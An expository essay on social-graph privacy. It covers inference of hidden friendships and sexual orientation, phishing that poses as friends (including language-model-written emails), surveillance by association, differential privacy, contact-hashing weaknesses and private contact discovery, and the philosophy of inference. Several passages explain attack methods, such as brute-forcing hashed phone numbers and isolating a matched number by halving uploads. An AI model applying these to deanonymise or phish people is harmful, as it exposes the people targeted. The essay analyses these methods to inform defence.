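Accuracy figures can also mislead when a trait is rare. Gizmodo reported that the Friendster research could predict sexual orientation with 60% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. In the paper by Sarigol and colleagues, 60% is the highest precision for gay women in the first test, and the program found only 2% to 4% of the gay women. Of 10,000 people, about 200 would be gay women. At best, the program would name about 13 people, eight of them correctly, and miss the other 192 gay women. Anyone it named would have good reason to worry, but the program couldn't be used to find out whether a particular woman was gay, because it would almost never give an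 answer.

The evidence on sexual orientation is also thin. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a systematic review from 2018, found only seven studies that inferred it from digital traces. Researchers have measured the accuracy of such guesses. Someone could plausibly lose a job or be outed to their family because of one, but these studies don't report any such case.

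### Reaching people through their friends

A friendship can also give others access to someone's data. Before 2018, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook data through an app that collected information about everyone who installed it and about their friends. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* estimates from a model of Facebook's network that 270,000 installations would have exposed 68 million US profiles, about 250 per installation. Facebook's figure was 70.6 million. The loss of data is well documented, but that doesn't show whether it changed anyone's vote.

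Researchers have also used friend lists to try to prevent HIV. *Using Partially-Observed Facebook Networks to Develop a Peer-Based HIV Prevention Intervention* describes a study that looked for influential friends of young Black men who have sex with men. With consent, the researchers downloaded the friend lists of 298 participants, which included 182,998 people who were not in the study. They had privacy protections in place. A hypothetical risk is that if such a list leaked, a reader might draw conclusions about people just because they had befriended a participant.

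### Messages from a false friend

Researchers have measured how much a friend's name helps a scammer. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues collected friendships between Indiana University students from public web pages. They sent students emails that seemed to come from a friend and linked to a fake login page. 72% entered their real university password on that page, compared with 16% of students who got the email from an unknown person at the university.

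Email services now block many messages with forged senders, so the same trick would be harder today. An attacker can instead copy someone's profile and contact their friends from the fake account. *A comprehensive review of security threats and solutions* reports that this causes much fraud but doesn't measure how often it works.

An attacker can use a language model to write a different message for every target with little effort. In 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues had a model search the web for information about 101 volunteers and write them personalised emails. Of those who received fully automated emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Of those who received a generic email, 12% clicked. The 54% isn't comparable with the 72%, because these emails didn't pose as coming from friends and clicking a link is less serious than giving away a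 password. But an attacker could easily have a model write personalised emails that do pose as coming from friends, and current models write better than those in the test.

### Suspicion by association

Police have used people's ties to each other to decide whom to watch. In 2013, Chicago's police department had a list of 426 people it considered most likely to be involved in gun violence, based partly on whether someone arrested with them had later been killed. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) found that people on the list were no more likely to be shot or killed than a comparison group, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. This finding doesn't show whether police were arresting the wrong people. Being arrested together is also a different kind of tie from friendship.

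The evidence from immigration cases is anecdotal. In August 2019, US border officers turned away Ismail Ajjawi, a Palestinian student on his way to Harvard. He told The Harvard Crimson that an officer had questioned him about his friends' political posts on social media, and that he had posted nothing political himself. The government let him in before classes began but never confirmed his account of why he had been refused.

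In March 2025, immigration agents detained Badar Khan Suri, an Indian researcher at Georgetown University. The Department of Homeland Security accused him of spreading Hamas propaganda and having close connections to a senior adviser to the group, an apparent reference to his father-in-law. The family tie was public, so nobody needed a program to infer it. A federal judge ordered his release in May.

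*ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) plans to monitor "all social media activities" in real time. The plan includes daily summaries of negative posts about the agency. It has led to a lawsuit over free speech, and an ICE document says people can opt out by not posting (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit*). The reported plan is about what people post, so it isn't evidence that ICE investigates people because of their friends. But if ICE started analysing social ties, not posting would be poor protection, because friends' posts and friend lists would still be online.

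Searching for dangerous people among the friends of known ones would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose one person in 10,000 is dangerous, and friends of a dangerous person are 20 times as likely as anyone else to be dangerous. Even then, 499 out of 500 of those friends are harmless.

### Suggestions that expose people

A service can harm people by showing a correct guess to the wrong person, as Facebook's friend suggestions reportedly did to a psychiatrist's patients. Kashmir Hill also reported for Gizmodo in 2017 that Facebook suggested some of a sex worker's clients to the account under her real name, even though she used a separate phone number and email address for work. These are individual reports, and outsiders can't tell how common such cases are.

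Someone who has fled an abusive partner could be exposed in the same way. Suppose Nora changes her number and opens an account under an invented name. Ana saves the new number and uploads her contacts again. If Nora's former partner is still friends with Ana, he and the new account have a common neighbour, and the service might suggest the account to him. A journalist's source could face a similar risk if the source and a colleague had both saved the journalist's number. Both examples are hypothetical, but they require only a contact upload and a program that counts common neighbours.

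## How far can friendships be protected while the graph is still used?

A service could prevent most of these harms by not keeping a social graph, but then it couldn't suggest friends or show new users which of their acquaintances already use it. Researchers have tried to keep such features while revealing less about individual friendships. Most of their methods either add random errors to what a company releases or stop information about friendships from reaching the company.

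### Hiding one tie or a whole person

Differential privacy is a limit on how much a program's output can depend on any one record. Suppose G and G′ are two versions of a graph that differ in one record, and A is a program that makes some random choices. A has ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair of graphs and every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[A(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(G′) ∈ S]

What differential privacy hides depends on what counts as a record. Under edge differential privacy, the two graphs differ by one tie. Someone who sees the output can learn little about whether Ana and Carla are friends, even if they know every other tie in the graph. Under node differential privacy, the two graphs differ by one person and all of that person's ties, which hides whether Nora is in the graph and therefore how many people know her.

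Seeing the output can multiply an attacker's odds of being right about the record by at most e^ε. This limit is 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1 and 7.4 when ε is 2. *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (Jiang, Pei and colleagues, 2021) gives typical ε values as 0.01 to about 1.1.

Node privacy reduces accuracy far more than edge privacy does. Suppose a company wants to publish the number of ties among 1,000 people. The standard method adds random noise whose average size is the largest change that one record could cause, divided by ε. Under edge privacy, a record is one tie, which changes the count by 1, while under node privacy it is one person, who could change the count by about 1,000. With ε = 1, these are also the average errors in the published count. If the true count were 10,000, an error of 1,000 would be 10%.

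Even edge privacy can require a lot of noise for other statistics. In a graph of 1,000 people, one new tie between two people could complete a triangle with each of the other 998, so a count of triangles needs nearly 1,000 times as much noise as a count of ties.

### Flipping answers at random

A company can publish a whole graph with edge differential privacy by using randomised response. It records "yes" for each pair of people who are tied and "no" for each pair who aren't, then flips each answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). When ε is 2, that probability is 0.119. A "yes" is then 0.881/0.119 = 7.4 times as likely for a tied pair as for an untied one, which is e^2, the maximum ratio that edge differential privacy allows at this ε.

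With 1,000 people and 10,000 ties, there are 499,500 pairs, and the published graph would look like this on average:

| | Reported as tied | Reported as not tied |
|---|---|---|
| Really tied | 8,800 | 1,200 |
| Not tied | 58,300 | 431,200 |

A reported tie is real 13% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pair. The published graph has nearly seven times as many ties as the real one, but anyone who knows the flipping probability can correct for it and estimate the real number of ties, typically to within about 300.

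On a large service, false ties would far outnumber real ones. With the same ε, each of Facebook's 721 million users in 2011 would have had about 86 million false friends.

The 13% applies to one reported tie considered alone. Suppose an attacker knows that Ana is friends with either all five members of a family or none of them, and thinks there is a 2% chance that she is friends with all five. The five answers are then five measurements of the same fact. If the published graph shows ties to four of the five, the chance that she is friends with the family rises to 89%. If it shows ties to all five, the chance is 99.8%.

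This is consistent with the guarantee, because edge privacy with ε = 2 limits what an attacker can learn about a single tie. For five ties together, the limit is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that differential privacy can protect people much less when records depend on one another, as friendships do.

An attacker who knows nothing about families can use common neighbours to judge which ties are real. Suppose everyone in the example has 20 friends. Because of the false ties, two strangers with no friends in common would appear to share about 18 in the published graph, give or take 4. Two friends who actually share 15 would appear to share about 26. If the published graph also shows a tie between them, the chance that the tie is real is much higher than 13%.

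### Can friend suggestions keep friendships secret?

Dev's only confirmed friend on the service is Ben. If the service suggests Ana to Dev because they have a confirmed friend in common, Dev can work out that Ben and Ana are friends, even if both have hidden their friend lists.

Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011), in *Personalized Social Recommendations*, proved that suggestions based only on the graph can't be both accurate and strictly private for everyone. They considered a program that makes one suggestion to one person. If the best candidate shares ten friends with that person, and the program's suggestions share four on average, its accuracy is 0.4.

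The proof uses a thought experiment. An accurate program must usually suggest one of the few people who share many friends with Dev. Millions of others share none, so at least one of them, say Zoe, must have a tiny chance of being suggested. Now tie Zoe to Dev's friends, one at a time, until she shares more friends with him than anyone else does. The program must now suggest her more often than anyone else. But under edge differential privacy, each new tie can multiply her chance by at most e^ε. If her chance has to rise by a factor of Γ, and this takes *t* ties, then

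ε ≥ (ln Γ) / *t*

To keep ε below this, the program would have to give Zoe and everyone like her a reasonable chance from the start, which leaves less chance for the good candidates.

In one of the examples, a network has 400 million people, at most 100 of whom are good suggestions for a given user, and *t* is 150. With ε = 0.1, no program can guarantee an accuracy above 0.46. The limit is about 0.01 if *t* is 50 and 0.99 if *t* is 200, so the conflict between privacy and accuracy almost disappears for very well-connected people. For suggestions based on common neighbours, *t* is at most slightly more than the user's number of friends. Users with few friends therefore get the worst suggestions, although they probably need them most.

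Machanavajjhala and colleagues also tested a standard private method, which favours better candidates but gives everyone some chance. They used common neighbours on a sample of 96,403 Twitter users. With ε = 1, its accuracy was below 0.01 for 98% of users. The proof shows that any private program would have had an accuracy below 0.03 for 95% of them, so the poor result was not just a flaw in this method. Raising ε to 3 helped little, and accuracy was still below 0.1 for more than 95% of users.

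Results were better on a smaller, denser network of Wikipedia users who had voted or stood in administrator elections. With ε = 1, accuracy was below 0.1 for 45% of users but above 0.9 for a few.

The proof assumes that every friendship is secret and that the program uses no other data. A service could make better suggestions from friendships that both people have made public, or from interests that users list themselves. It would then need to add noise only where it used secret friendships.

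### Publishing an altered graph

*Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a company that knows which friendships its users have hidden and wants to publish the rest of the graph. Leaving out the hidden ties isn't enough to protect them, because the people they connect can still be close together in the published graph. In data from the music site LastFM, pairs whose ties the researchers had hidden were still 2.5 steps apart on average, compared with 5.6 for pairs who had never been tied.

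The method changes the visible ties as well:

1. Train a simulated attacker, in this case a graph neural network, to predict ties from the current version of the graph.
2. Test how well it identifies the hidden ties.
3. Adjust the visible ties, and optionally add some false ones, so that the attacker does worse. A penalty keeps the graph close to the original.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, regularly training a new attacker from scratch.

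The researchers hid a random 10% of the ties in each of six networks. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the altered graph reduced most attacks to an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. A program trained on the altered graph could still predict other missing ties with an AUC of 0.81 and sort papers by subject with an F1 score of 73%.

Stronger protection made the graph less useful on every network Wu and colleagues tested, though they call the loss tolerable. Most of the older methods they tried, which included randomised response, couldn't reduce the attack to guessing.

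Randomised response also scales badly. It ran out of memory on a network of 28,281 people, where flipping answers with ε = 2 would create about 48 million false ties. The new method can alter a graph of 100,000 people in about nine minutes on a desktop computer.

The new method protects only the ties that the company selects, and Wu and colleagues picked those ties at random in their test. A friendship that someone conceals because it lies outside their usual circle may need different changes to the graph. They also acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might do better than the one they simulated, and that lowering the average risk can leave some people exposed.

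Any attacker has a proven minimum failure rate, which rises as the method runs. But in this proof, an attacker fails by getting anything wrong about the full set of hidden ties, even if they correctly identify 99 friendships out of 100.

### What can one person do alone?

Companies decide whether to use any of these methods. In *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms*, Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2018) asked what users could do themselves by adding or removing friends. Suppose Ana and Carla unfriend each other on the service but want to keep seeing each other in secret. They still have two common neighbours, Ben and Nora, and a Jaccard score of 2/3.

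| What Ana does | Common neighbours of Ana and Carla | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ben, Nora | 0.67 |
| Befriends Dev | Ben, Nora | 0.50 |
| Unfriends Ben | Nora | 0.33 |

Befriending Dev lowers the score only because Ana now has more ties. It also gives Ana a shared contact with Pia, so an attacker might suspect that friendship instead. Unfriending Ben removes actual evidence. The researchers proved that removing a mutual friend in this way can never raise the pair's score on any of nine common measures, including Jaccard and Adamic/Adar.

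Finding the best set of changes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large network. But a simple rule works reasonably well, which is to unfriend whoever connects you to the most people you want to hide.

Waniek and colleagues tested how well one person could hide a tie in a phone network of 248,763 people by making only ten changes. Removing ties made the hidden one harder to find, but adding ties did not change the AUC, a measure of how well an algorithm predicts hidden ties. In other experiments, hiding was generally easier in networks where people had more ties.

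The drawback is that Ana has to drop a real friend to keep the secret. Befriending strangers would be less painful, and the researchers cite an estimate that 55% of Facebook users accept requests from people they don't know. But it works less well and may show them her profile.

Unfriending people also works only against outsiders who don't have an older copy of the graph. The service can keep a record that Ana and Carla used to be friends. Ana can't remove Nora as a common neighbour by unfriending anyone, because that connection comes from address books. The experiments tested only individual scores, not trained programs that combine many scores or also use posts and check-ins.

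### Why hashing phone numbers fails

Many messaging apps try to protect uploaded contacts by converting each phone number into a hash. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but anyone can hash every possible number and see which result matches. *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, by Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, narrowed the world's possible mobile numbers to about 118 billion, which an ordinary graphics card could hash in under 150 seconds.

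Websites protect passwords by adding a different random value to each one before hashing it. A service can't do that with phone numbers, because it could no longer match them.

A slower hash function, such as bcrypt, helps somewhat. With bcrypt, the same kind of card can try about 2,900 numbers a second instead of 795 million. It would need more than 15 months to try all 118 billion numbers, but only two days to try the 506 million possible US mobile numbers. An attacker could shorten these times by using more cards, and every user's phone would also have to do the slower calculation.

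Hashing does even less to protect contacts from the company that receives their numbers. OpenAI tells users that their phones send it their contacts' numbers, which it then hashes. The hashes could offer some protection if someone stole the database, but OpenAI receives the numbers unhashed.

### Matching contacts without revealing them

Private set intersection lets two parties find out which items are on both of their lists without showing each other the rest. In one common version, Ana's phone and the service each have a secret key:

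1. The service scrambles every member's number with its key and sends the scrambled list to Ana's phone.
2. The phone scrambles Ana's contacts with its own key and sends them to the service.
3. The service scrambles them again with its key and sends them back. It can't read them, because they still have the phone's layer of scrambling.
4. The phone removes its own layer and looks for the results in the list from step 1.

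Ana learns which of her contacts are members, and the service doesn't learn whose numbers she has. But the list is large. Hagen and colleagues estimate that for a service with two billion users, each phone would first have to download about 8.6 gigabytes. Splitting the list by region would shrink the download, but it would show the service which regions Ana's contacts are in.

Signal uses secure hardware instead. *Technology preview* (moxie0, 2017), by Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, announced a system that compares contacts inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer's processor. The phone first checks that the enclave is running the program Signal has published, then sends it the contacts in encrypted form. Even the computer's operator should be unable to see them. SecurityWeek quotes Marlinspike as saying that "the service learns nothing about the contents of the client request".

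An operator who can't read an enclave's memory may still see which parts of it the program uses. If looking up Nora's number always used the same part, the operator could learn that someone had asked about her. Signal therefore disguises the pattern of memory use with a technique called oblivious RAM. *Technology Deep Dive* (gconnell, 2022), a post from Signal's engineers, describes a faster version.

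This approach requires trust in the hardware and in Signal's code. CyberInsider reports that researchers at the security group V12 found two flaws that would have let a malicious server operator break into the enclave. They tested their attack on the same type of hardware that Signal uses and extracted a key that could have decrypted users' requests. Only someone who controlled the server could have used the flaws, but the enclave is supposed to protect against such a person. Signal has fixed both flaws.

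A recent legal case is consistent with Signal's claim that it doesn't know its users' contacts. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats…* (2026), US prosecutors asked in October about four phone numbers, only one of which had an account. Signal handed over the time the account was created and the date it last connected. This shows only what Signal had stored, not everything it could observe. Hagen and colleagues point out that a central messaging service can generally work out who knows whom by watching who messages whom, although Signal has tried to limit this.

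Neither private set intersection nor an enclave stops an outsider from submitting every possible number to find out who has an account. Hagen and colleagues did this for all US mobile numbers on Signal within a few weeks. Private set intersection can make such attacks harder to notice, because the service can't tell whether a phone keeps asking about new people. Hagen and colleagues propose a system that counts how many of a user's contacts have changed since the last request, without storing the contacts. Under their assumptions, an attacker guessing numbers at random would find about 2.5 users a day per account, 400 times fewer than under Signal's limits at the time.

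### Matching only when both people ask

Bluesky's contact import stops this kind of search in another way. Bluesky describes how an attacker could beat an ordinary system that shows which accounts match but not which numbers they belong to. The attacker uploads 10,000 random numbers and gets one match. The attacker can then find the right number in about 14 rounds by uploading half of the list from a new account, then half of the remaining numbers, and so on.

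Bluesky matches two people only if each has uploaded the other's number. The attacker would find nobody there, because strangers don't have the attacker's number in their contacts. Users must also prove that they own the number they registered with, so the attacker can't use someone else's. This design produces fewer matches, since both people have to take part.

Hashing two numbers together also makes a stolen database harder to use. Bluesky counts about 8.6 billion possible phone numbers, which gives more than 10^19 possible pairs. An attacker would have fewer pairs to search in practice because people tend to know others in the same region, so Bluesky also uses a slow hash function and a secret key kept in separate hardware.

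These measures protect against outsiders and thieves more than against Bluesky itself. The company holds the secret keys, so its servers must receive the numbers before they can compute the hashes. Users have to trust Bluesky to delete the original numbers and to keep its promise to use the data only for finding contacts. If it keeps that promise, it won't suggest Nora to a former partner just because Ana has both their numbers.

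Nora can still get an invitation to join. Bluesky says users send these invitations as text messages from their own phones, so it can't offer non-members a way to opt out.

### Who does each defence help?

| Defence | Non-members | Members who hide their friend lists | Pseudonymous members | People whose ties a model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge differential privacy | One tie at a time | One tie at a time | Very little | One tie at a time |
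| Node differential privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Altering the graph around hidden ties | Only if the company lists their ties | Yes | Not designed for this | Only if the model uses the altered graph |
| Unfriending mutual friends | No | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Private set intersection or secure hardware | Yes | No | No | For address-book ties |
| Matching only when both people ask | Yes | No | Yes | For address-book ties |

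The first four defences work only against outsiders, because the company still has the original graph. In principle, phones could flip the answers before uploading them, so the company would never receive the real ones. But to hide which numbers Ana has, her phone would have to send an answer for every phone number that exists. With ε = 2, it would report about 14 billion false contacts.

Edge differential privacy does little to protect pseudonymous members because an attacker identifies them from many ties at once. With ε = 2, a person's 20 ties together can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^40, so the guarantee gives them no protection in practice. Node differential privacy treats all 20 ties as one record, but the noise it needs would ruin most published graphs. Neither kind stops someone from guessing a friendship that the rest of the graph makes obvious, and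 people disagree about whether differential privacy should.

A company that trains a model on a social graph has to add noise both during training and when the model makes predictions, because an attacker can recover friendships from the graph used at either stage.

Private set intersection doesn't help Dev keep his invented name separate from his real one. If Ben has the number Dev registered with, Ben's phone will still find the account. On a service that requires both people to upload each other's numbers, Ben would find it only if Dev had also uploaded Ben's.

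## Does a correct guess about someone count as a breach of their privacy?

Suppose the service in the seven-person example correctly guesses that Nora and Omar know each other. It used only the address books that Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev uploaded, and a program trained on other people's ties to recognize the usual patterns of friendship. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a guess breaches anyone's privacy.

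### The case that it does

The argument has four premises:

1. Whether Nora and Omar know each other is a private matter. They have told neither the service nor the public.
2. Neither of them agreed to let the service find out.
3. The service now has good grounds to believe that they know each other.
4. Privacy protects people against others forming well-founded beliefs about their private affairs without their agreement.

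If all four are true, the service has breached their privacy. The best support for the fourth premise is a comparison with snooping. If an employee of the service had broken into Omar's phone and found messages from Nora, almost everyone would call it a breach. A good enough guess leaves the service with the same belief on equally strong evidence, and Nora has the same reasons to mind. The philosopher Lauritz Munch defends a "symmetry thesis" of this kind. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (Mainz, 2022) describes it as the view that there is no good reason to treat a statistical inference differently from an X-ray device that reveals the same information.

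The first premise can hold even if Nora and Omar have lunch together in a café every week, because a fact can be private from the service without being a secret from everyone. A harder problem is that the friendship is also Omar's, and he may be happy for anyone to know about it. If he told the service himself, he would also reveal a fact about Nora without her agreement.

The second premise is true of both of them, since neither has an account or has accepted any terms. Its weakness is that people don't usually need permission to draw conclusions about each other.

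Most guesses about non-members are too weak to satisfy the third premise. In the experiment by Horvát and colleagues, about 40% of the program's guesses were right under fairly favourable conditions. A service that knew only that Nora and Omar were on such a list should conclude that they are probably strangers. If they turn out to be friends, the guess was correct, but the service had no good grounds to believe it. The premise holds only for guesses that a service has good grounds to believe.

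As worded, the fourth premise also covers too much. Only about 2% of pairs in that experiment knew each other, so anyone who assumes that two random students are strangers has a true and well-founded belief in about 98% of cases, and nobody would call that a breach. Whether a correct guess is a breach must depend partly on how much the service learned, and perhaps on whom it learned it from.

### A wrong guess, an unread guess and a friend's guess

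Skopek (2020), in *Untangling Privacy*, distinguishes a loss of privacy from a violation of privacy, both of which the word "breach" can mean. A loss depends on the outcome, while a violation depends on how that outcome came about. If losing privacy means that another person now knows the fact, either can happen without the other.

Munch has proposed that privacy rights protect people against certain forms of inquiry. His example is PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency. He thinks it could violate the rights of people whose information it collected, even though the agency mostly never examined that information. Knowing a fact and setting out to discover it can come apart in Nora and Omar's case too:

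| What happens | Someone now knows | Someone set out to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The service guesses right and an employee reads it | Yes | Yes |
| The service guesses wrong | No | Yes |
| The service guesses right but nobody reads it | No | Yes |
| Ben notices by chance that they are friends | Yes | No |

If the service guesses wrong, it has learned nothing true about Nora and Omar. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone could violate their right to privacy, although it could obviously harm them. But if only correct guesses count as breaches, whether one occurs depends on luck. Horvát and colleagues' program treated the pairs it got wrong exactly as it treated those it got right. Someone who objects to the inquiry would object to all of those guesses, and arguably to the scoring of every pair.

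If nobody has read a guess about Nora stored in a database, nobody has formed a belief based on it, so she hasn't yet lost any privacy to a person. But a thief or an investigator could open the database tomorrow.

Ben's case is the hardest for the fourth premise. Suppose he hears Omar use a nickname that only Nora's friends use. He is now at least as sure of the friendship as the service was, and neither Nora nor Omar agreed to let him know. If having the belief were itself wrong, Ben would be as guilty as the service, but hardly anyone would say he had done anything wrong.

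Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, compares privacy violations with discrimination and argues that a belief about someone wrongs them when it rests on an illicit reason. Her view lets us condemn some beliefs without condemning Ben's. If Ben had instead decided that Nora and Omar must know each other because they belong to the same ethnic minority, he could have wronged them even if he was right. A program that relies on homophily might do the same.

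### May people infer whatever they like from what they already know?

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote in 1975 that people have no right against others knowing a fact about them, only against certain ways of finding it out, such as looking or listening. Mainz builds on this with his Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

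In one of Mainz's examples, Jones often talks about his pickup truck to his neighbour Tim, a data scientist. Tim trains a model on public data and finds that people who own that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He then uses the model to predict the politics of Jones, who has kept them to himself. Jones chose to talk about the truck, the data was public, and the model only did a calculation. Mainz argues that if every step was permissible, it is hard to see where a violation could have occurred.

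Mainz reasons the same way about Facebook using people's politics to infer the politics of a friend who never joined. People constantly draw conclusions about someone from what that person's friends say, and he sees no difference in principle when a company does it to many people at once, or more accurately. He accepts that the company could still do wrong by using the guess to manipulate voters.

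The principle covers only information that someone obtained legitimately, so it doesn't clear the service in Nora and Omar's case. Mainz concedes that Facebook may have failed this test when it imported contacts without the consent of the people listed. He also allows that someone who asks for information while hiding what they can infer from it might be obtaining it by deception. A service that asked for Ana's contacts "to find your friends", while planning to map people who had never joined, could fall under that exception. The principle is a stronger defense for an outsider who reads friend lists that users chose to publish.

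Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reject the principle even for information that people publish themselves. They argue that people give up their right to privacy only over what they mean to reveal. In their example, an actress called Annabel posts her DNA online to promote medical research, without realising that a specialist could detect a rare disorder in it. A researcher called Brian detects the disorder and tells the newspapers. They argue that Brian violates her right to privacy, even though she published everything he used.

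They compare sharing a phone number to lending a key. If you give a neighbour your key so that he can water the garden, he may not use your swimming pool, even though the key lets him reach it. Nora gave Ana her number so that Ana could call her. By the same reasoning, this didn't entitle anyone to use the number to find Nora's other friends.

If inferring a private fact can infringe someone's right to privacy, perceptive people would keep infringing others' rights. Rumbold and Wilson raise this objection themselves, imagining that Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduces her disorder from her stories. They accept that he infringes her right if he makes any effort to work it out, knowing that she wants to hide it. But they say that nobody has a duty to avoid a conclusion they can't help drawing, and that the duty applies only to people with reason to think that someone wants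 the fact kept private. They add that other considerations can justify an infringement, as when someone tells the family that a sister has lost her job so that they can support her.

Mainz replies that this is still far too demanding. If Tim knew he couldn't stop himself from guessing Jones's politics, he would have to look away when Jones parked the truck and put his fingers in his ears when Jones talked about it.

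This objection is good against a duty on neighbours but much weaker against a duty on companies. A company's inferences aren't involuntary, because someone has to write the program and decide to run it. The limits that Rumbold and Wilson set may help the company more. Under those limits, the service has a duty only if it has some reason to think that Nora and Omar want their friendship kept private, and staying off a social network is poor evidence of that. So their view might permit a routine guess about two classmates but not one about two patients of the same psychiatrist.

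Many people object to inferences from public information. In 2014 Samaritans, a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity, launched an app called Radar that scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. The charity did not ask permission from the people whose tweets it analysed, and said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. It took the app offline permanently nine days after the launch, following a petition and widespread anger. The reaction shows what people expected, but does not settle whether Samaritans had violated a right.

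### Is a general pattern a leak?

Researchers who work on differential privacy usually count it as a breach to learn what a particular person contributed to a dataset, but not to learn how a population behaves. Ten of them made this case in a reply to a study of the 2020 US census (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*).

The study had tested predictions of the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and where they lived. The predictions were as accurate with census data protected by differential privacy as with the older data, and the study concluded that the new system might not protect everyone. Bun and colleagues answered that the system was working as intended. The predictions relied on which surnames are common in each ethnic group and on the ethnic makeup of each area, so they didn't reveal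 how any one person had filled in the census form.

Bun and colleagues compare this with the discovery that smoking causes cancer. Anyone who hears that Mr S, a 40-year-old man, smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer, but the scientists who found the link before he was born did not violate his privacy. Bun and colleagues write that saying otherwise would "define science to be a privacy attack".

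*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) raises the same objection to the common practice of measuring privacy by comparing what an attacker believes about someone before and after a data release. By that measure, any study that taught the world something useful about smokers would violate every smoker's privacy.

Horvát and colleagues' program learned its rules from other people's friendships. It would have learned the same rules if Nora and Omar had never existed, so the rules can't contain any leaked information about them.

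But a guess requires both the general rule and some facts about the person. In the smoking example, somebody first has to say that Mr S smokes. Bun and colleagues take that for granted and defend only the rule. For Nora and Omar, the corresponding fact is that Ana and Ben have both of their numbers, which the service learned from address books. The argument therefore justifies training the program but not using the address books.

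Edge differential privacy can't make up for this. Nora and Omar have two common neighbours, and that count is the same whether or not the data contains a tie between them. The count therefore meets the guarantee perfectly for that tie, with ε = 0, even though it is the evidence that they know each other.

Adding noise to protect the ties that do go into the count may not help either. Suppose Nora and Omar had 20 common neighbours and the service released only that number, with noise set at ε = 1. The noise would average 1 in size, so the released number would usually be close to 20. Nobody could be sure whether Ana in particular had Nora's number, but Nora and Omar would still look like friends.

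Differential privacy assumes that learning about one record from other records is not a violation, as Han and Wang point out in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*. They examine how much such reasoning can disclose about an individual. A proof that a method satisfies differential privacy does not show that the definition covers everything people have reason to care about.

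### One tie leaves traces in others

Friendships also differ from smoking because one friendship can cause others. This point is central to the criticism of differential privacy in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011).

Suppose two circles of friends once had no ties between them, and an attacker wants to know whether Ana, from one circle, befriended Pia, from the other. If she did, the two will have introduced their friends to each other, and there will now be about 40 ties between the circles instead of about five. A company publishes the number of ties between the circles with edge differential privacy and ε = 1, as before. A published figure of 41 makes it almost certain that Ana and Pia became friends. Deleting their tie before counting would barely help, because the true number would only fall from 40 to 39.

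Kifer and Machanavajjhala used models of how networks grow. In one of them, Forest Fire, a newcomer befriends one person, then some of that person's friends, then some of theirs. The survey *Private Graph Data Release* (2021) explains that early events in such a model affect later ones, so an observer can easily tell which of two starting graphs a network grew from.

They also proved, more generally, that no useful release can be safe against every attacker, whatever the attacker already knows. Suppose an attacker knows that Nora and Omar are friends if and only if their town has more than 10,000 friendships. Any accurate estimate of the number of friendships could then reveal whether they are friends. That knowledge is absurdly specific, but a release that was safe against every attacker would have to protect against someone who had it. Anyone who promises privacy therefore has to assume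 something about how the data were generated.

Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* goes further, stating that differential privacy implicitly assumes that different users' records are independent. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) disputes this reading. The limit concerns a change to one record while all the others stay the same, so it holds whether or not the records are independent. An assumption is needed only for the different claim that nobody can learn much about Ana from the output. In the example, the record of Ana and Pia's friendship had almost no effect on the published number, but the other 39 ties revealed the friendship.

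The two sides agree about what an attacker can learn from the published count but disagree about which of the two claims should be called privacy. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) accepts that differential privacy, "by design", leaves out some of what others can infer about a person from correlated data. The two claims set the same limit if people's data are independent, but friends' data are correlated.

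Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed Pufferfish, a framework in which a company states which facts it wants to hide and what it assumes about how the data came about. But in the example, a company that wanted to hide whether Ana and Pia had ever become friends would have to disguise the difference between five ties and 40. With ε = 1, that takes noise with an average size of about 35, which would make the published number nearly useless. Choosing the stronger definition therefore means giving up statistics that other people may need.

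### Who can consent to sharing a tie?

Ana's address book is hers in the sense that she wrote it and needs it, but almost everything in it describes other people. She could at least ask Nora before uploading it.

Nobody could ask Nora to consent to the general rule that the program applies to her. Thousands of strangers supplied the data behind it, and removing any one person's data would barely change it. Barocas and Levy call this a similarity-based dependency. They also describe difference-based dependencies, in which what others reveal singles someone out. If a service has a record that one of Omar's three flatmates is his sister, and two of them mention that they have no brother, it can infer that the third is his sister, though neither of the two said anything about her. Asking for consent suits the upload much better than either of these cases.

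The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Privacy Is Power* (2020) that nobody has the moral authority to sell their personal data, because it also contains other people's data. Her argument is strongest when a sale exposes something serious about a person who had no say. But a general rule requiring both people's consent to share any fact about them would go too far, because Ana would need Nora's permission to tell her own mother that they had met for lunch.

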